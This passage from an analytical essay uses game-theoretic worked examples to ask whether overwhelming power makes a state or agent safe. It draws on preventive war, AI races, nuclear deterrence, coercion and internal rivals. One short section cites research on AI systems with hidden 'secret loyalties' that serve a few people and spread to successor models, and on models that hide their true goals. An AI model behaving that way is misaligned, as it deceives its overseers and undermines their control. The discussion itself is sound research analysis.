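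Herbst and colleagues (2017) found that unequal strength led to more conflict when the two players each named the share they wanted and fought if their demands were incompatible, but not when the experimenters proposed the division. They attribute this to uncertainty about what the other player would demand. Equal players can both expect a demand for half, but when one player is three times as strong as the other, several divisions are plausible.

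The laboratory results are weak evidence about states, since the subjects risked small sums and nobody could destroy anything. But they suggest that inequality causes trouble mainly when the sides can't easily agree on what the inequality entitles each to.

### Power and benefits

The political scientist Robert Powell made that idea precise in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). He argued that the danger comes from a mismatch between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits such as territory. Parity and inequality can each be peaceful or dangerous, depending on what the two sides already have.

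Suppose two states divide a territory worth 1. State 1 holds a share q, would win a war with probability p, and would lose c1 by fighting. It expects p − c1 from a war, so it has no reason to attack if q is at least that large. By the same reasoning, state 2, whose cost of fighting is c2, has no reason to attack if q is at most p + c2. Both are satisfied when

p − c1 ≤ q ≤ p + c2.

If state 1 is much stronger, with p at 0.9 and c1 at 0.1, a war is worth 0.8 to it. If it already holds 90 percent of the territory, neither it nor its weak neighbour has a reason to fight. With the same balance of power but only 50 percent of the territory, it can credibly threaten war and will demand more.

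A demand doesn't have to lead to war, because the weaker state can give way. But state 1 may not know how much its neighbour will concede. Suppose the neighbour's cost of fighting is either 0.02 or 0.2. In the first case it will fight rather than keep less than 0.08 of the territory, and in the second it will give up everything. State 1 can safely demand 0.92, or demand the whole territory and risk a war worth 0.8 to it. Demanding the whole territory is better if state 1 thinks its neighbour is more than 60 percent likely to give up everything. If that likelihood is 70 percent, state 1 demands the whole territory, and there is a 30 percent chance of war.

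Studies that compare only the strength of the two sides reach very different results, partly because equally dominant states can have different demands. A state that obtained favourable terms long ago may have little left to demand, while one that has just pulled ahead may want to revise the treaties it signed when it was weaker. Its neighbours can often foresee this and may prefer to fight before it grows stronger.

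## Attack before dominance is reached

A state far ahead of its neighbours may have little to fear from them, but it first has to get through years when they could still stop it. The neighbours that expect to lose most from its dominance have the most reason to act in those years. So the threshold claim could be true of every dominant state and still be a poor guide for a state deciding whether to seek dominance.

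### Why a rising power can't bind itself

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why two states may fail to reach a settlement even when they agree on who is stronger. A rising state could offer its rival permanently generous terms, and the rival would accept if it believed the offer. But nothing can force the rising state to keep its promise, and once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more. The rival foresees this and attacks to avoid having to accept worse terms later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

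Suppose two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a disputed region. The stream is worth 1 in total, including 0.1 from the current period. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting a war, and the winner keeps everything from then on. The declining side would win today with probability 0.5, so attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to it. In peacetime the rising side sets the terms, as in Fearon's model.

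If the declining side will have no chance of winning next period, the rising side can take everything from then on. The rising side can offer it at most the whole of the current period, worth 0.1, to wait, so the declining side attacks. If the declining side's chance will instead fall only to 0.45, it could still fight a war worth 0.35 next period, and the rising side would have to leave it at least that much. That is worth 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 today. With the 0.1 from the current period, waiting can be worth 0.415, and peace is possible.

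| Declining side's chance of winning next period | Most it can get by waiting | What it does (attacking is worth 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.460 | Waits |
| 45% | 0.415 | Waits |
| 40% | 0.370 | Attacks |
| 20% | 0.190 | Attacks |
| 0% | 0.100 | Attacks |

The threshold is about 43 percent, so an expected drop of seven percentage points in one period is enough to start a war between equals who understand each other perfectly.

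The danger is over after the shift, because a side with no chance of winning would get −0.1 from attacking and therefore submits. The prospect of the rising side crossing the threshold causes the risk, which peaks before the crossing.

The rising side also loses from the attack. If the two sides had stayed equal permanently, it could have kept 0.6 and left its rival 0.4. Because the rival attacks, the rising side expects only 0.4. The 0.2 difference is a strategic cost of power, caused by strength the rising side doesn't yet have.

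Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and gives a general condition for it. Let M1 and M2 be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by force, B the value of the whole future, and δ the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Peace breaks down if

δ × M1(next period) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)].

The left side measures how fast the rising side is gaining, and the right side is what the two save by not fighting. In the example, each can secure 0.4 today by fighting, so the saving is 0.2. A rising side that is certain to win next period could secure 0.9 then, which is worth 0.81 today. That is a gain of 0.41, which exceeds 0.2, so war follows regardless of which side sets the terms. For smaller shifts, it matters who sets them. If the declining side does, it attacks only if its chance of winning is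 about to fall below 23 percent, compared with 43 percent if the rising side does.

Whether the declining side attacks depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. Suppose its chance of winning a war falls from 50 percent to 44, 37, 29 and 20 percent, and then to zero. Attacking is never better than waiting, provided the rising side hands over nearly all the benefits of each period during the decline. The rising side can therefore leave its rival helpless in five steps without a war, but doing so in one step would provoke an attack.

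A rising state can also protect itself by growing less. In the example, it gets 0.6 if its chance of winning rises to 55 percent and stays there, but only 0.4 if its chance is set to reach 100 percent. Fearon notes that such a state may want to limit its new strength or give some of it away. He interprets the old European practice of compensation as an example of this. Under that practice, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

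The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war, but probably would not have caused one by itself. States also sometimes forgo preventive war. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

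### When the climb is worth the risk

Suppose a state's present position is worth 0.4, dominance would be worth 1, and it would have nothing if its rivals stopped it. The expected value of seeking dominance then equals the chance of success, so the state should try only if that chance is above 40 percent. A state whose present position is worth 0.8 would need a chance above 80 percent. States that are already well off therefore have less reason to gamble on dominance than struggling ones, even if both would be equally safe once dominant.

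Rivals can deter a state from climbing to dominance only if their attack would probably work. Suppose they are certain to attack but would stop the climb only half the time. If we leave aside losses from the fighting, the state with 0.4 should still climb. Rivals would have to succeed at least 60 percent of the time to deter it.

Several moderate risks can together make pursuing dominance a bad choice. Suppose a state racing to build very advanced AI has a 70 percent chance of each of three things: getting there first, avoiding or surviving an attack, and keeping control of what it builds. If these risks are independent, it succeeds only about 34 percent of the time. Odds this low would give countries a reason to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026)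 argues that self-interest could drive countries towards such a moratorium.

A state also takes a risk by staying where it is if a rival is seeking dominance. If there is an even chance that the rival will become dominant and leave the state with nothing, the value of the state's present position falls to 0.2. Any chance of success above 20 percent then justifies seeking dominance. Two states may both seek it for this reason, although each would prefer that neither did.

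Fear of a disaster may not stop them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In the standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the fixed cost of striking. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 120. If D doubles, the figure rises to 220.

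In the AGI race, the size of a global catastrophe, D, does not affect a state's decision whether to wait, because waiting does nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. This result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, waiting does reduce the risk, and D matters again.

### Would states attack an AI project?

Advanced AI might cause the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to war in Fearon's and Powell's models. If AI systems took over AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and a small lead might quickly become a decisive one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage. The name refers to mutual assured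 destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A state would race because it expected a decisive military advantage, but the same expectation would give its rivals a reason to go to war. Katzke and Futerman would prefer that states not develop superintelligence at all.

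Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the case for MAIM into three claims:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
2. It would then disrupt American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and the other two about 60 percent each, assuming the earlier ones hold, so the probability that all three are true is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how three fairly plausible steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. The possible attacks range from hacking data centres, through missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck its electronics. Delaney thinks the most severe attacks are by far the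 least likely.

Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, rate the danger much lower in their 2025 article *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. Patell and Guest place this group at the low extreme of the authors they cite, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

According to the newsletter Import AI, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect whoever develops advanced AI first to gain a decisive, rapid and durable advantage. The worked example has all three features, since the declining side's chances fall to zero within one period and stay there. If any of the three were missing, waiting would be worth more.

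Rendall and colleagues point out practical reasons why states might not attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Even if no state chose to bomb a data centre, an AI race could make war more likely over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

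In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself argues that a decisive advantage from AGI is not likely enough to warrant preemptive attacks or an intensive arms race, mainly because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive. In another chapter, Miles Brundage argues that the usual reasons to think such wars unlikely are weaker for AI. The superpowers had a long time to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and build military contacts, while AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. Both could be right, because an attack might be unjustified and still tempt a government that had little time to think.

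A government would also have to decide when to act. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states could find reliable signs that a rival was near a tipping point. Delaney adds that a state might expand its computing power so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war, much like the five-step decline in the example. But vague threats can still deter, because a state that doesn't know where its rival's limit lies may stay well short of it.

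*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would make the threat of attack explicit. It would allow limited military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, against a state developing superintelligence. Force would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and it would have to stop once the threat was gone. A clear rule could lower a state's expected chance of reaching dominance, and states that comply would know how to stay safe.

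The leading state could instead make an attack less likely to work by making the AI industry more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In the worked example, the declining side has no reason to attack once its chance of winning today is 20 percent or less, because an attack is then worth no more than the 0.1 it could get by waiting. But protecting an industry takes time, and a rival that sees the work may attack before it is finished.

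### Making restraint believable

A state on course for dominance could also try to convince its rivals that it would leave them alone. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such an assurance credible. They use *restraint* to mean that the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made it easy to do so.

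They identify two main obstacles. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a promise made today has to hold when the United States is far stronger. The state in the climbing example would gain 0.6 by going from 0.4 to 1. It would keep a promise not to do so only if breaking that promise meant losing at least 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 it has now.

The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. A country may elect a more aggressive leader, or its present leaders may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c the rival's cost of a preventive war, and V the rival's loss if the dominant state exploits its position. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back only if

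p ≤ c / V.

If war would be a quarter as bad for the rival as domination, it will tolerate a risk of domination of up to 25 percent. If it thinks American policy has a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the risk is 19 percent over two years and 27 percent over three. The rival would therefore accept a two-year wait for American dominance but not a three-year one.

States usually show that they are sincere by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

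| Kind of cost | When the state bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party |

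Sunk and instalment costs don't work well here as signals of restraint. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one does, so it will pay at least as much to look harmless. Once it is dominant, the money it has spent gives it no reason to hold back.

The other two can work only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from exploiting its dominance. Damage to its reputation is probably too small a loss. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments might no longer have the power to punish the United States.

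Placing assets with a third party, known as *escrow*, could be a stronger deterrent. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike the adversary and the host at the same time. A harder problem is that losing chips worth a fortune today might matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

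Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make domination impossible or extremely difficult rather than merely costly. For example, American AI systems might lack the most threatening abilities or refuse to use them against other countries. But users often get AI systems to break their developers' rules, and rivals would find it hard to verify that no secret system existed. Ordinary scientific research might also produce dangerous weapons, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor.

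Weapons could have built-in limits. An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have an incentive to trigger it with a fake attack, while an enemy would try to hide a real one from it. A weapon that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location. *Automatic degradation* would instead disable some of a state's most important assets if that state struck first, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

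Other measures need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest think one of these alone would probably not be enough, but several together might be. Some could backfire. For instance, other countries might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

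Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Patell and Guest also think credible restraint is difficult if rivals are certain that the United States will gain one. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which rivals are unsure.

### Why doubt about dominance helps

A rival may doubt that a DSA is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other governments. If the rival thinks each of these is 50 percent likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. That is half the 25 percent threshold for attacking in the earlier example, so the rival would hold back even without a perfect guarantee. If it were certain of the first two, it would hold back only if it thought the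 third was no more than 25 percent likely.

The promise may not have to last forever either, because a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs protection only until then. Temporary measures, such as holding chips in escrow for a fixed period, could be enough.

Talk of winning an AI race could make a rival more likely to attack. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite both as examples of a growing belief in the United States that the race has already begun, though they do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If such statements raised a rival's second and third probabilities from 50 to 80 percent, and the first stayed at 50, the chance of all three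 would rise from 12.5 to 32 percent. The rival would then prefer to attack, even though American technology had not changed.

Limited evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI affect what officials and experts recommend. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The exercises do not show how a government would behave in a real crisis, or whether its response would include an attack.

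According to Import AI, RAND's findings leave experts with an awkward choice. They can tell leaders how powerful AI may become, which might increase the risk of a preventive attack, or they can say little and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. But Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may be less likely to start a war over it but more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

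## Costs that remain after dominance, and gains that shrink

Even after a state gets through the years in which its rivals could have stopped it, and becomes far stronger than all of them combined, they may still be able to hurt it badly, contrary to the third premise of the threshold claim. Some may still have nuclear weapons, and others may own things that force can't take. The state may also run into an equal it didn't know about, or lose control of its own generals.

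### Retaliation by a side that can't win

Nuclear deterrence rests on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, specialists in technology and security policy, argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article that AI probably won't eliminate this capability. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't push Russia very far on the matters Russia cares about most.

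A state could escape retaliation by destroying all its rival's weapons at once, by cutting the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or by shooting down whatever the rival launched. AI might help with each. But the rival can hide, move or multiply its weapons, often with simple technology, and an attacker can't rehearse the real attack. Disabling the rival's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if Britain no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles automatically.

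An almost perfect strike would still leave many weapons. The written summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), uses the example of a strike that is 95 percent effective. Against a rival with 300 weapons, 15 would survive. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, and the results were independent, it would destroy all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance of destroying them all would be about 74 percent.

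A leader whose adviser promises a 95 percent chance of destroying everything should still refuse to attack if failure would be more than 19 times as bad as success would be good. In the earlier missile example, failure was only five times as bad as success was good, so that state would attack at any chance above 83 percent. Deterrence therefore depends on leaders who value their cities more highly than that state did, or who don't believe the adviser. They would have good reason not to believe the adviser because, as Lalwani points out, nobody could test the claim in advance.

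Specialists also disagree about the value of partial success. Many academics think a small surviving force deters almost as well as a large one. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty.

Who is right in this disagreement affects how the strategic cost of power changes as a state nears complete superiority. Rivals that fear a first strike may keep their launchers moving or let junior officers decide when to fire, which Winter-Levy warns makes accidents more likely. Suppose the chance of an accidental war rises steadily from 1 percent, when the strong state can neutralize none of its rival's weapons, to 10 percent, when it can neutralize them all. As in the missile example, the strong state would lose 50 from full retaliation.

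| Share of the rival's weapons the state can neutralize | Expected loss if damage falls with the number of weapons left | Expected loss if any surviving force does full damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If damage falls with the number of weapons left, the cost is almost gone at 99 percent. If any surviving force does full damage, the cost keeps rising until the last weapon and then disappears. The threshold claim is true at 100 percent in both columns, but in the second column a state at 99 percent is in the worst position, and it would find it very hard to know whether it had reached 100.

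Other writers expect AI to overcome these obstacles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as predicting a military advantage that would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Pimpale makes the case in detail in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. In this account, the main obstacle is expense, because states already know how to build better surveillance and missile defences but can't afford enough of them. A shorter version, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

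Missile defence matters most to Pimpale's argument because it would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each about 55 percent effective, and Pimpale imagines many thousands. A state with a large enough lead in AI might need two to five years to turn that lead into a usable advantage. Its rival would deploy countermeasures, but the leader could answer each one faster.

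Defenders tend to adapt slowly. In a 2026 document on international security, OpenAI imagines that from 2030 research on detecting submarines advances ten times as fast with AI. In that scenario, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years ahead of the level now expected at the end of that submarine's life. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also notes that states take a very long time to modify their strategic systems, but suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate.

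Winter-Levy agrees that deterrence could fail for a time if AI advanced faster than other states could adapt. The danger would be greatest if rivals could not see the advance, as with a better way to analyse intelligence that a state already collects. But Pimpale's plan also requires a huge construction programme, which rivals would probably notice.

Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, thinks a country that alone had powerful AI would probably still lack a DSA, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes the opposite, that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate its rival so completely that no second strike is possible. This assumption restates the third premise, so the paper's results can't be evidence for that premise. Retaliation is a serious objection when a state's lead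 is recent or short, but it becomes a weaker one if the state stays ahead long enough to rebuild its defences.

A state with such an advantage might not need to use it. Pimpale suggests that the state could reveal what it had built, and that its rival might then give in without a fight. But the state would be relying on threats, and strong states have a poor record with threats.

### Threats and promises from the strong

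Slobodan Milošević ignored American demands to withdraw Serbian troops from Kosovo in 1999, and Saddam Hussein rejected American demands before both Gulf Wars. Art and Cronin studied 15 prominent cases in which the United States tried to coerce another state, and found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes (cited in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021, *Coercion and the credibility of assurances*).

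*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that threats in these data are more likely to succeed when the threatening state is weaker relative to its target, and also when it has no nuclear weapons, which the critic thinks is too strange to be true.

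Sechser's choice of cases may partly explain strong states' poor record with threats. The collection includes only explicit demands, so it omits cases in which a small state gives way before a powerful neighbour demands anything. It also includes threats that may have been insincere, such as the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003. Some scholars think the United States would have invaded whatever Iraq replied. Strong states may therefore have more influence than this record suggests.

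They may also fail more often because they ask for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* examines the problem in Powell's example, where a state makes a demand without knowing how much its target fears a war. Suppose the two dispute territory worth 1, and there is a 30 percent chance that the target is tough, meaning it would lose relatively little by fighting. The table compares a moderately strong state with a stronger one.

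| | Moderately strong state | Stronger state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 60% |
| Own loss from a war | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tough target's loss from a war | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Weak target's loss from a war | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Most that a tough target will give up | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Most that a weak target will give up | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Best demand | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the threat fails | 0% | 30% |
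| Expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The stronger state's threats fail more often because it is strong enough to gamble. It is still better off than the moderately strong state, so these failures don't show that power has a strategic cost. In this model, the threatening state's payoff always rises with its power.

That can change if the target expects more demands later. A weak target that gives in reveals its weakness and will face a large demand next time. If it fights, the other state may think it is tough and demand less. Suppose both sides value the next dispute at 80 percent of the present one. Being thought tough is then worth 0.12 to a weak target facing the stronger state, so it will give up 0.78 rather than 0.9.

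Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate this concern for reputation. If the stronger state overlooks it and still demands 0.9, every target refuses, and the state gets only 0.5 from the war. The moderately strong state, which asked for 0.6, does better. Strength hurts the stronger state here only because it leads to a mistake, since a state that recognized the target's concern could ask for less or offer something in return.

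Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a new border farther from Leningrad. He turned down Finnish counteroffers, partly because he didn't believe Finland would dare to fight. After his threat failed, he got the territory only through a war that lasted more than three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland ended up giving up more territory than he had originally demanded.

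An agent with overwhelming superiority would lose little from Goliath's curse. If the prize were worth 1, and the agent had a 99 percent chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.01 by fighting, it could expect 0.98 from the war, so mistakes in its threats could lose it at most 0.02. The curse therefore weakens as the agent loses less by fighting and becomes more certain to win.

Distrust can do more lasting damage when an agent needs something that force can't provide. Suppose a king can borrow 10, invest it in a project that yields 15 and repay 12, for a profit of 3. Lenders will trust him only if defaulting would cost him more than the 12 he would save. He gets the loan if they can impose a penalty of 13, but if he becomes powerful enough to reduce the penalty to 5, they refuse and he loses the profit. Becoming even stronger doesn't bring the lenders back. But if he could seize the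 10, he would end up with 15 and wouldn't need a loan.

Charles II of England stopped payments to many of his creditors in 1672. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament more control over royal finances, the government could borrow far more than earlier kings had.

Ideas, skilled work and loyalty are harder to seize than money in a vault. Winter-Levy makes a related point about Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology than its opponents but still couldn't impose the political outcome it wanted. Growing stronger can therefore continue to hurt an agent that depends on willing cooperation, however far ahead it already is. Promises an agent made before it became dominant raise the same problem of trust, but a dominant agent doesn't have to solve that problem if it can produce everything it needs itself.

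### Equals it has not met

An agent can be certain only that it is stronger than the rivals it knows about. A state might have a secret weapons programme, for example. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a far greater hidden power, the *cosmic host*, which is whatever being or group of beings has the most influence over the universe as a whole. It might consist of distant civilizations, advanced AI systems, the creators of a simulation in which we live, or a god. Bostrom thinks that such a host may well exist and may have norms that it expects newcomers to follow. If so, a newly created superintelligence would have prudential as well as moral reasons to be a good neighbour.

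The possibility that a stronger party exists matters most to an agent that already has nearly everything it wants. Suppose an agent's payoff is 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, and expanding would bring the last 0.01. If there is a 2 percent chance that a stronger party exists and would respond by cutting the agent's payoff by 0.5, the expected loss from expanding is 0.01, slightly more than the expected gain of 0.0098. An agent with 100 units and an unbounded goal would have more reason to expand. If it could double its holdings with a 2 percent chance of losing everything, its expected gain would be 98 units and its expected loss 2.

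This reasoning assumes that the unknown party would punish expansion. It might instead prey on the weak, or never notice whether the agent expanded, and extra resources would help the agent defend itself. Nobody has evidence about how such a party would behave, so its possible existence is a reason for caution only if it seems more likely to punish expansion than to prey on weakness. An unknown rival on Earth is easier to reason about, since states often respond to one another's growth.

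### Rivals within

A dominant ruler still has to act through other people. The more the ruler controls, the more a general or minister could gain by taking over.

Suppose a ruler has 100 units and ten commanders, and each commander has a 2 percent chance of seizing everything by rebelling. If we leave punishment aside, the ruler has to pay each one at least 2 units to make loyalty worthwhile, which costs 20 units and leaves 80. Now suppose the ruler conquers a second country and has 200 units, but needs 35 commanders to hold it all. If each still has a 2 percent chance of seizing everything, the ruler has to pay each one at least 4 units, which costs 140 and leaves only 60. The ruler is worse off after doubling the realm, even though no foreign power threatens it.

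The result depends on whether each commander's chance of success falls as the number of commanders rises. If it falls enough that the ruler always pays out 20 percent of the total, the ruler keeps 160 units and gains from the conquest. Rulers have long tried to lower that chance by dividing their armies and having their subordinates watch each other.

AI could make each subordinate less important or much more dangerous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI systems with *secret loyalties*, which would appear to serve an institution while serving a few people. Such systems could pass their loyalties on to the next generation of AI, until armies and governments relied on systems with secret loyalties. Researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought thinks secret loyalties would be especially hard to detect in a project whose technology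 was far ahead of its overseers', so a large lead could make this danger worse.

An agent whose delegates reliably shared its goals wouldn't have to buy their loyalty. A ruler who replaced commanders with trustworthy machines could keep all 200 units, but would need a way to check that the machines were trustworthy. The threshold claim holds only if overwhelming superiority includes superiority over one's own subordinates.

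### Why a leader gains less from more power

The costs of power may persist after dominance, but an agent's main reason for acquiring more power fades. In a contest, an extra unit of power is worth most to a side that is level with its rival. Under the difference form, in which the result depends on how many more units one side has than the other, the extra unit is worth

k × p × (1 − p) × the prize,

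where p is the side's chance of winning. Suppose k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100. One more unit is then worth 1.00 to a side that is level with its rival, 0.42 to a side that is 50 units ahead, 0.07 to one that is 100 ahead and 0.001 to one that is 200 ahead. If each unit costs 0.05 to maintain, a leader will let its lead shrink to about 109 units, where it still wins nearly 99 percent of the time.

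The formula gives the same values for a side that is behind by the same number of units, so a weak side also has little reason to build up its power. If it stops trying, the leader needs less power to stay ahead. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) calls this weaker incentive on both sides of a wide gap the *discouragement effect*. Close rivals instead experience a *Red Queen effect*, in which each keeps building up power because the other does, and neither gets ahead.

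Both effects appear in a model by Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) that Papazyan extends. A state and its civil society each build up power over time to win conflicts over resources. If a player already has x units of power and builds more at the rate I, its cost is

c(I) + max(γ − x, 0) × I.

The first part of the cost rises more and more steeply as a player builds faster. The second is an extra cost of growing for weak players, those with less than γ units. If the two sides start close together, they compete and move along a narrow corridor towards equality. Outside the corridor, one gives up and the other becomes a dictator.

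The dictator always ends up with less power than it would have had under equality, because it has no strong rival to keep up with. A simplified, one-period version shows why. Suppose the prize and k are as before, holding x units of power costs x²/100, and building up power from nothing costs another 25. Two established equals each hold 50 units and receive a payoff of 25 after costs. A dictator whose rival has nothing holds only about 33 units, which is enough to win 79 percent of the time and gives it a payoff of about 68. The rival would profit from fighting back if it didn't face the cost of starting again.

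Papazyan finds that this result doesn't carry over to societies with many competitors. Dictators there can be weaker or stronger than each member of an equal society, and in large societies stronger dictators are far more common. The one-period example shows how a dictator can be stronger. With ten equals, each has only a 10 percent chance of winning, so an extra unit is worth little, and each holds 18 units. A dictator facing nine rivals with no power holds about 50, because the nine together still win more than half the time and the dictator still has a lot to gain. Papazyan also finds that equality always becomes unstable once a society is large enough, so power ends up with one person or a few.

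The discouragement effect therefore begins only when a leader is well ahead of all its rivals combined. A dictator can be many times as strong as any single rival and still have good reason to build more power. Once a leader has overwhelming superiority, however, extra power adds almost nothing to its chance of winning. An agent that wanted power only for protection would stop there, unless it had to keep growing to stay ahead.

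### Goals with and without a limit

Whether an agent continues to acquire resources after it is safe depends mainly on what it wants them for. Suppose an agent cares only about one project, which needs 100 units of resources. With exactly 100 units, the project has a 10 percent chance of failing because of an accident. Each additional 100 units held in reserve halves that chance. The second hundred adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, the third adds 2.5 and the fourth adds 1.25. If acquiring each hundred is as bad for the agent as a 2-point fall in the chance of success, it will stop at 300 units.

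An agent whose goal is *linear* in resources, such as making as many copies of something as possible, values every unit equally. Other goals fall between these cases, with diminishing returns but no limit. For example, each doubling of resources might be worth the same. The table shows how much each agent values another 100 units, compared with how much it valued the same gain when it had 100.

| Resources already held | Goal that needs 100 units | Each doubling worth the same | Linear goal |
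|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 1 |
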